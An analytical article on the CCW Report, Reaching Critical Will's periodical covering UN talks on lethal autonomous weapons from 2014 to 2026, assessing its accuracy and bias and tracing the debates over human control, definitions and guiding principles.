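# The CCW Report: Reaching Critical Will's coverage of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

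## What the CCW Report is and how it is made

The CCW Report is a periodical about the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), has published it since the talks began in May 2014. WILPF, a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, wants these weapons banned. The CCW Report is useful to outsiders because it records which government objected to which word, what reason its delegate gave, and who answered, which official documents mostly leave out.

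### The treaty and its meetings

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states in November 2026. The convention provides a framework, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons in effect want a sixth protocol, and they like to cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed on it before blinding lasers had come into use.

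CCW states, which the treaty calls "high contracting parties", decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted in *Report on Activities* (2014) that a single government could have stopped the talks from starting. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has pressed for a ban since 2013. The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. In November 2026 two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and one on explosive remnants of war, closed without agreeing on an agenda, because Russia would accept one only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, an article in the newsletter Spoiler Alert, that many other multilateral bodies could have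 settled the matter by a vote.

From 2014 to 2016, delegates discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings of experts. Outside specialists gave presentations and delegates responded, but they did not negotiate. The chair then wrote a report "under his own responsibility", in the words of the 2014 mandate, so no government had to agree with it.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. It is a meeting of delegations, not a panel of specialists. Any CCW state may attend, as may states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. CCW states set the group's task and number of days in a decision called a mandate. The group must adopt its report by consensus, under the terms reproduced in Wareham's *Report on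 Activities* (2017). A single delegate can therefore have a sentence removed from a GGE report by objecting to it, which no delegate could do with the chair's report in 2014.

The GGE can recommend treaty negotiations, but only the convention's high contracting parties can open them. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years to review the convention and set future work. The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in December 2016. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that the Sixth ended on 17 December 2021 without a conclusive agreement. The Seventh, in November 2026, led to more talks until 2028 but no mandate for a treaty, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

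CCW documents call the weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while campaigners call them "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". CCW states have never agreed on a definition. The closest they have come is provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of elements for a possible instrument. It describes a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If the definition requires all three functions, a weapon whose operator identifies the targets and leaves the rest to the machine could fall outside the rules. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that a few observers objected for this kind of reason when "identify" came back into the draft, and that they found the chair's added subparagraph on the point inadequate.

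An older disagreement is over whether lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) exist yet. France told the 2014 meeting that it did not count existing automated and remotely controlled systems as LAWS, and most delegations there spoke of future weapons. In 2017 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published a survey of systems that could already select and attack targets with automated functions, including loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. How urgent the talks look depends a good deal on whether a reader has future weapons or these existing systems in mind.

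The table lists the talks by year, based mainly on Digital Watch's overview. An asterisk marks a volume number inferred from the sequence between dated issues.

| Year | Body | Mandate in brief | CCW Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Informal meeting of experts | Discuss questions about the emerging technology | Vol. 1* |
| 2015 | Informal meeting of experts | Continue the discussion | Vol. 2 |
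| 2016 | Informal meeting of experts; Fifth Review Conference | Continue the discussion; decide on a formal group | Vols. 3–4* |
| 2017 | GGE | Examine the issues, building on the expert meetings | Vol. 5 |
| 2018 | GGE | Characterise the weapons, assess human-machine interaction, identify policy options | Vol. 6* |
| 2019 | GGE | Continue on the same questions | Vol. 7* |
| 2020 | GGE | Explore and agree on recommendations | Vol. 8* |
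| 2021 | GGE; Sixth Review Conference | Finish the recommendations; decide on further work | Vol. 9* |
| 2022 | GGE | Continue; consider proposals for measures | Vol. 10 |
| 2023 | GGE | Continue | Vol. 11* |
| 2024 | GGE | Formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument | Vol. 12 |
| 2025 | GGE | Continue on the elements | Vol. 13 |
| 2026 | GGE; Seventh Review Conference | Finish the elements; decide on next steps | Vol. 14 |

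### Format and authorship

In its early years, the CCW Report was published daily during meetings. The index page of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Meeting of Experts 2015* (2015) lists an issue for each day from 13 to 17 April, then a final edition. Ray Acheson wrote or co-wrote the editorial in five of the six issues. Acheson's only co-author was Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard for these weapons. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, wrote the lead article in the other issue.

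An issue dated to the opening day has no debate to report yet. The four-page issue for 13 November 2017 instead carries articles and notices. Wareham's lead article, *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, argues for a ban and asks states for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada describes letters in which artificial intelligence researchers urged the Australian and Canadian governments to back a ban. The issue also announces two new PAX reports, one of them the weapons survey, and gives the programme for a side event, a lunchtime briefing outside the official meeting, whose speakers come mostly from the Campaign's member organisations. It shows signs of haste, as Hannon puts the signatories of the Australian letter at "more than 100" and, a few lines later, at "more than 122". Later issues in a session cover the debates. Wareham's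 2014 account refers readers to the CCW Reports for the plenary discussions and for four of the Campaign's side events.

By 2025 the CCW Report no longer came out daily during sessions. Reaching Critical Will (2025) lists a preview on 24 February, a week before the March session; an issue on 11 March, four days after the session ended; and another on 3 June about an online consultation. The issue on the annual meeting of 12 November, by Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, came out two days after that meeting, which leaves only No. 4 for the whole September session. The change is a loss for anyone using the CCW Report as evidence, because someone writing after a session knows the outcome and tends to keep what led up to it, whereas a daily writer has to record what seems important at the time.

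The later issues also mix reporting with argument, leaving readers to separate the two. In the main article on the March 2026 session, Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the order in which delegations read the draft, quotes Pakistan, Belgium and the International Committee of the Red Cross by name, and closes with a call for negotiations: "The world cannot afford to continue to live without such a treaty." Attribution also varies between issues. In the January 2026 issue, on an online consultation that the chair held for observers, Acheson attributes most points to "a few participants" or "one delegation", so readers can seldom tell who raised an objection.

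The staff is small. Acheson directed Reaching Critical Will in 2014, edited the CCW Report in 2017 and was still writing for it in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who later led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, was on the team that took notes at the first meeting. Laura Varella, who has a background in human rights law, first worked for the programme as a consultant, mainly on explosive weapons in populated areas, and was its coordinator by March 2026.

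Reaching Critical Will sends the CCW Report to a mailing list during meetings and also keeps an archive. On its *Disarmament Fora* page, the programme says it provides statements, documents and resolutions along with "timely reports on the negotiations". The archive makes the CCW Report easier to check than most advocacy writing, because readers can compare a quotation with the speech it came from. The programme does similar work at other forums, including a daily on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

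### Affiliation and use

Reaching Critical Will is open about its aim. "[W]e are seeking a ban on both nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons," Acheson wrote in *May 2014 E-News* (2014). The people who write the CCW Report also take part in the talks it covers. At the meeting that the first CCW Reports covered, Acheson spoke for WILPF and called for a pre-emptive ban. WILPF is a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and sat on its steering group in 2017.

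The 2017 masthead states that membership and carries a disclaimer that the views in the publication are "not necessarily those of WILPF or the Campaign". The disclaimer is a reason to attribute each opinion to the person who signed it, but it does not make the publication independent. On the same front page, the Campaign's coordinator tells states what to do.

The bias is more likely to show in selection and tone than in misquotation, because a delegation can protest a false quotation and the archive often holds the text. For example, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) says that Russia "took the conference hostage" at the November 2024 annual meeting. But Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* quotes Russia's conditions at length: each non-governmental body could speak once, in a special segment after states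 had finished discussing the agenda, and only in a "nonpoliticized manner". It also gives Russia's argument that the existing rule on observers was vague, so a reader who rejects the hostage metaphor still has the facts of the dispute.

The Campaign is the heaviest documented user. Wareham compiled its activity reports on the 2014 and 2017 meetings partly from the statements on Reaching Critical Will's website and partly from notes that Acheson and, in 2014, Fihn took at the meetings. The reports also drew on notes by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and her Harvard students. Still, a Campaign report and the CCW Report may agree because they share a source, so their agreement should not be treated as independent confirmation.

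People outside the Campaign also use the archive. Løvold's article on the 2026 dispute links to a 2022 European Union statement on Reaching Critical Will's website. It also quotes a critique of consensus, held on the same site, by Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office. Løvold also favours new rules but works separately, so the newsletter is a useful second account of the 2026 talks.

### Other records, and closed doors

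The CCW Report can be checked against four kinds of document. The official reports are authoritative about what states agreed but contain little else, because the consensus rule keeps out anything a state would not accept. In 2021 the GGE could not agree on how to reflect its deliberations, and the chair's summary went into an annex. The CCW Report adds most where states disagreed, because the official record is weakest there.

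Working papers give a government's position in its own words, but only states may submit them. Nine states did so for the 2017 session, including Russia and the United States for the first time. Video recordings preserve the public sessions. The United Nations also offers searchable transcripts, which it notes are made by speech-recognition software and are not official records. They can contain errors. The transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026 gives the name of Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, as "Robert van den Bos", and LAWS as "Laws". The recording is therefore the source to use for exact quotations.

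None of this helps much when a meeting is no longer public. In March 2022 Russia held up the opening of the GGE, complaining of discriminatory barriers to its participation. After two days the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, moved the session into an informal format so that discussion could begin, which ended the recording and the live stream. Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, asked for the stream to continue. The chair agreed, but Russia refused. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* also attributes the end of the webcast to Russia's insistence.

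Some closures are more routine. In March 2026, Varella reports, delegations held informal consultations without civil society on Tuesday and Thursday evening, and the chair circulated a revised text on the Wednesday night between them. The CCW Report's writers could compare the versions before and after, but they could not hear who had asked for a change in the consultations or what anyone had offered in return.

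Before the Seventh Review Conference, its president-designate and the chair-designate of the committee that handles autonomous weapons held closed consultations with diplomatic missions, starting on 28 October 2026 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On the opening day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and the talks went off camera. States worked out the final wording in a closed meeting that ran from Friday into the early hours of Saturday. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the successive drafts on the screen almost hour by hour. Its evidence on motives is much weaker. It reports that delegates "murmured" in the hallways that the Russian delegation lacked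 instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

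## Reports of open debate: the expert meetings of 2014–2016

The first three meetings took place mostly in open session and produced very little agreed text. According to UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office, only the 2016 mandate let delegations "agree by consensus on recommendations". The CCW Report's evidence from these years therefore consists of records of who said what. Its editorials also infer what most states wanted, and those inferences need more checking than the quotations.

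### 2014: a phrase in common

Fihn (2014), in *A cautiously optimistic first day*, reported that over 30 governments spoke on the opening day. Most speakers raised concerns about whether autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, particularly the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol banning the weapons in advance. Canada said existing IHL was sufficient. Human Rights Watch replied that if existing law could deal with every problematic weapon, "there would be no need for the CCW to exist". This is a fair point about the treaty's history, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons need their own rule.

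The argument became more precise when lawyers addressed it. *Meaningful deliberation* (Acheson, 2014) reports that all three scholars on the legal panel thought existing law adequate and expected autonomous weapons to comply with it better than soldiers do. One of them, Marco Sassòli, said a machine need only recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would", as quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant who opposes a ban and had written on the subject for France's Policy Planning Staff. Acheson objected that the panel relied on assumptions about future technology. The objection is sound, but it also applies to opponents of the weapons. In the final edition, Acheson called the case for the weapons theoretical and the case against them "concrete", although most delegations thought the weapons did not exist yet.

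Much of the legal dispute concerns when a human must make the judgment the law requires. The United States and Matthew Waxman, a panellist, placed it before launch, when a commander weighs the situation and decides to deploy the weapon. David Akerson of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, answered that the machine does its targeting and killing after launch, with no human in the loop. Article 36 therefore proposed to the meeting a ban on weapons "operating without meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "individual" is important because a commander who sends a weapon to patrol an area for a week makes one decision, but the weapon may carry out many attacks.

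Acheson wrote in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that by the end of the week meaningful human control had "emerged as the primary point of common ground". But India found the concept vague, and the United States said that it left out much of the human activity involved in developing, acquiring and using a weapon. Pakistan thought human control a "weak" position if states adopted it as an alternative to a ban.

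The Campaign's report on the meeting repeats Acheson's sentence about common ground almost word for word, so it cannot serve as confirmation. Boulanin and Grip used official statements and the chair's report for *Humanitarian arms control*, their chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They found agreement that the discussion was preliminary, but contrasting views on what states should do. When Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development, Spain called it premature and France said it would hamper civilian research. Acheson's account of the chair's report is accurate on this point, listing a ban as one of four options and noting that most states wanted more discussion first. Only the phrase "emerging consensus" is too strong, since the chair had also recorded that some delegations thought the concept needed further study.

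### 2015: from a majority to a prohibition

*The ethics of action* (Acheson, 2015) reports that on the first day of the 2015 meeting most delegations argued that the use of any weapon requires meaningful human control. The Campaign's count supports a weaker claim. Of the 32 states that Wareham lists in the opening debate, 18 "expressed interest in the concept". That is a majority, but a state can be interested in a concept without regarding it as a legal requirement.

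Acheson also named Sri Lanka, with Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan, as arguing that a ban was necessary. According to Wareham, Sri Lanka said only that the CCW must discuss a ban. A year later, in an April 2016 issue, Acheson again counted Sri Lanka among the supporters of a ban, but the Campaign's list from that meeting does not include it. The Campaign had no reason to leave out a supporter, so the CCW Report probably overstated Sri Lanka's position both times.

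The larger leap comes in the final edition, where Acheson, in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons*, observed that most delegations wanted humans to keep control and concluded that "on this basis" states should begin formal work on a treaty banning the weapons. For the Campaign, to which WILPF belongs, this is hardly a leap. Wareham explains that a ban sets out what states must not do and a requirement of human control sets out what they must do, "but the result is the same". Many governments disagreed. Germany, whose phrase about "a line that should not be crossed" Acheson had quoted with approval, ruled out acquiring such weapons, but then asked for a formal group "to discuss and propose transparency measures". South Korea wanted common understandings before any ban.

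Morley (2015) covered the same week for the Arms Control Association's magazine in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, and found widespread agreement that controlling the weapons was important but no agreement on how to do it. A "small group of states" called for a ban. Sweden proposed sharing information, and Poland suggested keeping the systems away from undesirable buyers. China told the meeting that so few developing countries were in the room that it was hard to know what the majority thought.

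Acheson attributed the resistance to countries "determined to maintain their dominance in the hegemony of global violence". Acheson names none of them in the editorial and cites no statement in support, so the claim is best read as a statement of WILPF's political views.

In the same editorial, Acheson rejected two milder proposals, transparency measures and national weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check that a new weapon would be lawful. "Fully autonomous weapons don't need to be reviewed, they need to be banned," Acheson wrote. The United States saw reviews as an interim step. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, proposed a non-binding document of best practices, which he said would make reviews more consistent without endorsing the weapons.

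*Seeking action on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2016) makes a fuller case against relying on reviews, borrowed from Article 36. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own reading of the law, so one state may approve a weapon that another would reject. Each review also covers only one system, while the worry is about a general shift of control from people to machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is not a campaign member, likewise told the 2015 meeting that reviews were no substitute for international action. In 2016 India asked the states that conduct reviews how often they had rejected a weapon.

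Even so, Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), by two attendees of the 2016 meeting, one of them from the US Naval War College, reports that every state that addressed reviews endorsed them, except China and India. It names fourteen states that did so, the same number that then supported a ban.

Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) records that in November 2015 CCW states agreed only to a third informal meeting, although Acheson had asked for a process leading to a prohibition.

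### 2016: what counts as an autonomous weapon

By the third meeting delegations had been using the phrase "meaningful human control" for two years without saying what it required. Richard Moyes of Article 36 offered four elements, which Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, sets out:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. Its users have accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context of use.
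3. A human exercises judgment and acts in time, and can still intervene.
4. Someone is accountable, to a certain standard.

A weapon can meet some of these elements and fail others. One that behaves exactly as designed would still fail the second if its operator did not know who was in the target area. The list does not set thresholds, such as how much information is enough or how late an intervention may come. Article 36 admitted that its paper gave no "immediate answers" about what control is sufficient. Acheson quotes the admission, but only after introducing the four elements as a "clear definition".

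Moyes then defined autonomous weapons as weapons without this control. Several governments instead defined them by features of the machine, and their definitions differ most in how they treat weapons already in service.

| Proposed by | What makes a weapon count | Existing weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Has elements of autonomy and operates without meaningful human control | Depends on the control exercised |
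| Switzerland | Can partly or fully replace a human in tasks that IHL governs, notably targeting | Possibly included |
| United States | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Excluded, among them Patriot and Aegis defences and torpedoes |
| France | Moves, adapts, selects targets and fires with no link to the chain of command | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | Understands a commander's intent and decides by itself whether to act | Excluded |

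The Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the American entry, Acheson presents this design requirement as the second half of a definition, although Meier had told the meeting a day earlier that no definition was needed yet. Meier preferred "judgment" to "control" on the grounds that people shape a weapon's behaviour throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. Acheson replied that such a flexible standard leaves unclear how much judgment any single attack requires. Switzerland thought it premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems.

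Acheson accused some delegations of wanting to define autonomous weapons "in a way so futuristic as to be implausible", so that nothing they might build would ever count. On 13 April, Acheson's sentence included the word "perhaps", but the version published five days later in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons as support for prohibition* (Acheson, 2016) did not. The next sentence named Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom as states that placed the weapons in the distant future. As evidence that the weapons were closer, Acheson cited Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and destroys radar emitters automatically, and Britain's experimental Taranis aircraft.

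The charge fits the United Kingdom well. No weapon in 2016, including the Harpy, could understand its commander's intent, so Britain's promise never to deploy weapons without human control restricted it very little if the promise applied only to systems meeting the British definition. But the charge fits Japan and Russia badly. According to Wareham's report on the meeting, Japan defined the weapons as lacking meaningful human control over identifying a target and deciding to attack, which is close to Moyes's formula. Russia declined to give a definition. Acheson's list omits France, whose definition was among the most restrictive.

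The United Kingdom said that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define" and that highly automated weapons already in use did not belong in the discussion. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, France doubted that a fully autonomous weapon would ever be useful, since commanders need to know what is happening and keep operational control. Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico, which did not oppose a ban, joined opponents in saying that the weapons did not exist. Egypt asked why it should be difficult to ban them if everyone agreed that there were none.

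A narrow definition does not prove the motive that Acheson suspected, though none of this rules it out. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* makes the opposite accusation, that those who wanted to include non-lethal and existing systems were trying to move the subject to a forum more open to a ban. India, which had no definition of its own, told the meeting that the proposed definitions were "self-serving" because they sought to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons.

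### Fourteen states and sixty-seven

When the 2016 meeting closed, Acheson reported that fourteen states wanted a legally binding instrument and that most of the 67 that had spoken publicly had voiced concern. At the 2014 meeting, only five states had called for a ban. The fourteen included seven Latin American states (Mexico, Cuba, Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile) and four African states (Egypt, Algeria, Ghana and Zimbabwe), along with Pakistan, Palestine and the Holy See. The Campaign kept the list, and Chile joined it by telling campaigners to "put us on the list". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* accepts the number but points out that none of the fourteen could build such weapons alone or seemed likely to gain that ability.

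The figure of 67 includes every state that had given any view in a multilateral forum, so it means less than it seems to. Wareham's breakdown is 44 states in 2013, seven in 2014, fifteen in 2015 and one, the Philippines, in 2016. A year earlier, when the total was 58, Wareham noted that most had spoken to support holding talks. Acheson's claim that a majority voiced concern may well be right, but the editorial gives no tally.

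Voicing concern, accepting human control and wanting a treaty are separate positions, and states combined them in different ways. In 2015 China called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by these weapons worrisome but did not commit to a standard of control or a ban. In 2016 the Netherlands said it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but in the same statement it declined to support a moratorium. Pakistan wanted a treaty and distrusted talk of human control unless it led to one. An editorial that counts all three states as part of one movement towards prohibition is wrong about China and the Netherlands.

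Observers with no stake in a ban support the CCW Report's account of the debate on human control. Just Security says that most states "embraced the undefined term" but did not agree on how much control the law required. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* finds an "implicit consensus" that some human involvement is desirable, but disagreement over whether it should be a condition of lawfulness. The German chair, Michael Biontino, avoided this disagreement by using a new phrase, "appropriate human involvement", which delegations accepted in the recommendations as a matter for further study.

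Those recommendations proposed a GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Acheson called this "an unambitious mandate", and Wareham's report repeats the adjective, citing the editorial. The mandate was unambitious compared with the treaty they wanted, but a stronger one would probably have failed. Russia had warned in the closing session that it might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion, and China said only that it could live with the text. In April there had been wide support for about six weeks of meetings over two years. The Review Conference in December gave the group ten days in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

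## Reports on agreed conclusions: the GGE from 2017 to 2023

The GGE met for only five of the ten days planned for 2017. Too few states had paid their dues, so the British president of that year's annual meeting cancelled the first session. According to Wareham, Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later in the year, and 86 countries attended the GGE's first meeting from 13 to 17 November.

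The group had to adopt its report by consensus, so delegations began to argue over the report's wording as well as over policy. The CCW Report covered both arguments.

### A draft, paragraph by paragraph

On Thursday 16 November, delegations gave their views on what to do next, then reacted to the first draft of the group's report, by the Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill. Acheson (2017), in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, covers that day in Vol. 5, No. 5, dated 17 November. The title plays on China's complaint that some delegates were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. Acheson sorts states by the outcome they wanted:

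| Outcome | States named |
|---|---|
| Legally binding instrument | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Sri Lanka, Uganda; the Non-Aligned Movement as a bloc |
| Political declaration | Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Switzerland |
| Nothing concrete yet | China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea, United States |

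Latvia appears twice, and Acheson does not explain why. Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a treaty but could accept a declaration as a step towards one.

Acheson concluded that the vast majority of participating states wanted concrete action and that most of those wanted a binding instrument. The individual statements support the second conclusion, by thirteen states to seven, but thirteen is well short of half the 35 states that Wareham counted as speaking in the debate. There is a majority for a treaty among all CCW states only if the members of the Non-Aligned Movement are included. Venezuela spoke for this bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, but a bloc statement is weaker evidence of a member's position than a national one. India belongs to the movement, yet Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, reports that it warned that week against rushing to consensus on definitions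 or regulations.

The second half of the issue reports the objections to the draft. China asked the chair to delete the paragraph stating that IHL applied to autonomous weapons. It said there was no consensus on the paragraph, because IHL might rule the weapons out altogether. Switzerland replied that deleting it would raise doubts about whether IHL covered some weapons, and eight other states wanted the original wording. China then proposed saying instead that the weapons "should fully comply with IHL" and that states would look further into whether existing IHL was sufficient. New Zealand wanted "must" instead of "should", and the United States thought the line about sufficiency was premature.

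France wanted to remove a reference to whether autonomous weapons existed yet, and China, Italy and Spain agreed. Brazil and Egypt refused, and also objected to the word "potential" because some existing systems might need attention. Gill answered that without "potential" the text would imply that someone had deployed the weapons, a question he was trying to avoid. Russia insisted on keeping the word.

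According to Digital Watch's summary, the conclusions the group adopted state that every weapons system is fully subject to IHL, including the "potential development and use" of autonomous ones. China had tried to remove this paragraph, and Brazil and Egypt had tried to remove a word from it, but neither attempt succeeded. The official text doesn't show this dispute, so the clause reads like a platitude on its own. It passed into the principles of 2018 and 2019 almost unchanged. The conclusions also include the Netherlands' proposal that responsibility for deploying weapons should remain with states.

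The official reports leave out most of this. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), "some delegations" wanted a stronger mandate and others wanted to keep the old one. A list of working papers shows that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations, but there is no such list for the states that objected. Readers can check Acheson's attributions against the recordings of the 2017 session on the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) page. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has both drafts and the final conclusions.

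The account gives less detail about Friday, when states settled the text. On Thursday, Egypt had asked to delete a sentence about industry driving the technology, arguing that militaries drove it too. In the closing editorial, Acheson reports that the sentence survived two drafts before its opponents got it removed, but does not name them.

### Nineteen states and twenty-two

In the issue for 13 November, Wareham gave the number of states calling for a ban as 19. Four days later, Acheson wrote "at least 22". Both figures were right when written, because Brazil and Iraq joined the Campaign's list on the opening day and Uganda joined on the Thursday. The issues in between gave outdated figures of "only 19" on 14 November and "at least 20" on 16 November.

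The total includes states that could not take part in CCW decisions. The official 2018 list of participants shows Egypt as a signatory that had not become a party, and Ghana and Zimbabwe as observers from outside the treaty.

Acheson's lists of who backed a ban on a given day are less reliable than the running total. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, names China and Sierra Leone among states that "reiterated their support for a legally binding ban". Neither is on the Campaign's list of 22, and the next day's issue reports China resisting any tangible outcome. China's remarks explain some of the confusion, because a delegation could make them and still oppose every step on offer. China called for "fundamental solutions" over "interim placebos", said that weapons unable to comply with IHL must be prohibited, and thought a treaty without the major powers would be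 "meaningless".

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, the editorial that closed the session, argued that nuclear-armed states were defending autonomous weapons in the way they defend nuclear ones. Acheson named France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and noted that Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, supports a ban. The editorial paraphrases three arguments:

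- Other countries do not know what they are talking about, because autonomous weapons do not exist yet, or because those countries have no nuclear weapons.
- Nobody needs to worry, because governments will never deploy fully autonomous weapons, or because nuclear weapons are only for deterrence.
- The weapons bring humanitarian and military benefits.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest on reassurance, because in both cases governments ask others to rely on promises that outsiders cannot check. It is weak on ignorance, since nuclear weapons had existed for over seventy years and nobody needed a definition of them, whereas supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Uganda and Panama, called a working definition vital. The claimed benefits also differ in how easily they can be tested. Israel and the United States said autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm,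 which one could in principle test against existing weapons. Nuclear deterrence is much harder to test because when it succeeds, a war does not happen.

Having nuclear weapons also doesn't predict very well which states resisted. Of the six states that wanted nothing concrete in 2017, China, Russia and the United States had nuclear weapons, while the other three, Japan, Latvia and South Korea, were American allies without them. France, which Acheson named, was proposing a political declaration with Germany. Military research, which Acheson also mentions, predicts resistance a little better. Wareham's article of 13 November lists six countries investing in weapons with less human control, and four of them (China, Russia, South Korea and the United States) were among the six resisters.

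### The ten principles of 2018

The GGE met for five days in April 2018 and five in August. Reaching Critical Will published six issues on the August session. *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) made a sharp case that supporters of the Franco-German declaration gained nothing by asking for less than a treaty. If Russia and the United States would block a treaty in a body that decides by consensus, it argued, they would also block a declaration they disliked. Both countries did oppose the declaration, but France and Germany might still have persuaded them to accept some non-binding text, and the group adopted one within days.

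According to Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, few delegations had expected the GGE to negotiate principles at all, and some realised only on the last day that they were agreeing to text with consequences for later talks. They finished after one o'clock on Saturday morning. The outcome was ten "possible guiding principles", a list of policy options and ten more days of talks in 2019. Acheson called it frustrating, because Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had blocked anything beyond further discussion.

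Acheson was encouraged that six Latin American governments refused to accept principles mentioning the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. The guiding principles omit the word but keep the idea, since under one of them states should consider using the technology "in upholding compliance with IHL". Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) traces this line mainly to the United States. Austria and Costa Rica wanted references to both ethics and human rights, but only the reference to ethics was included. Russia and the United States had argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to these weapons.

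The mistakes in the daily issues are also useful. In *Effectuating our intention* (Acheson, 2018), written the day before the session ended, Acheson thought that states might agree on a slightly stronger mandate, which suggests that the outcome was still open. Acheson also complained that the chair had introduced new terms at the last moment, including "intelligent autonomous systems", but that term already appears in Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 conclusions.

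The same issue sets out the American case and disputes it. In a working paper, the United States argued that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and that engineering, testing and training could make them function as expected. It said the right degree of human judgment would vary with the weapon and its surroundings. In response, Acheson cited a programmer's warning about self-driving cars, that software enters a "code universe which no one can fully understand". The warning is a good reason to doubt the tests, but it does not answer the American point that no single level of control suits every weapon, from a ship's defences against missiles to a drone searching a town.

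Russia told the 2017 meeting that machines were already better than people at targeting. It argued that if states defined autonomous weapons by their targeting, they would be proposing to give that job back to humans, and Russia was not sure it wanted that. Most governments accepted that people should keep some control over targeting but disagreed about how much.

### The eleven principles of 2019

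In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, and CCW states endorsed all eleven that November. The table paraphrases the principles alongside comments by Richard Moyes, who wrote Article 36's commentary.

| Principle | Moyes's comment |
|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems | Adds nothing, and leaves out human rights law |
| (b) Humans keep responsibility; accountability cannot pass to machines | Useful, though states should take it for granted |
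| (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use, depending on context and the weapon's characteristics | Useful, but only a placeholder |
| (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a human chain of command | Overlooks commanders who are accountable for outcomes they could not reasonably control |
| (e) States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Restates an existing treaty duty |
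| (f) States should consider security, hacking, terrorism and proliferation | Could apply to any weapon |
| (g) Developers should assess and reduce risks | May open the way to a wider view of harm |
| (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold the law | Implies that armed forces already comply |
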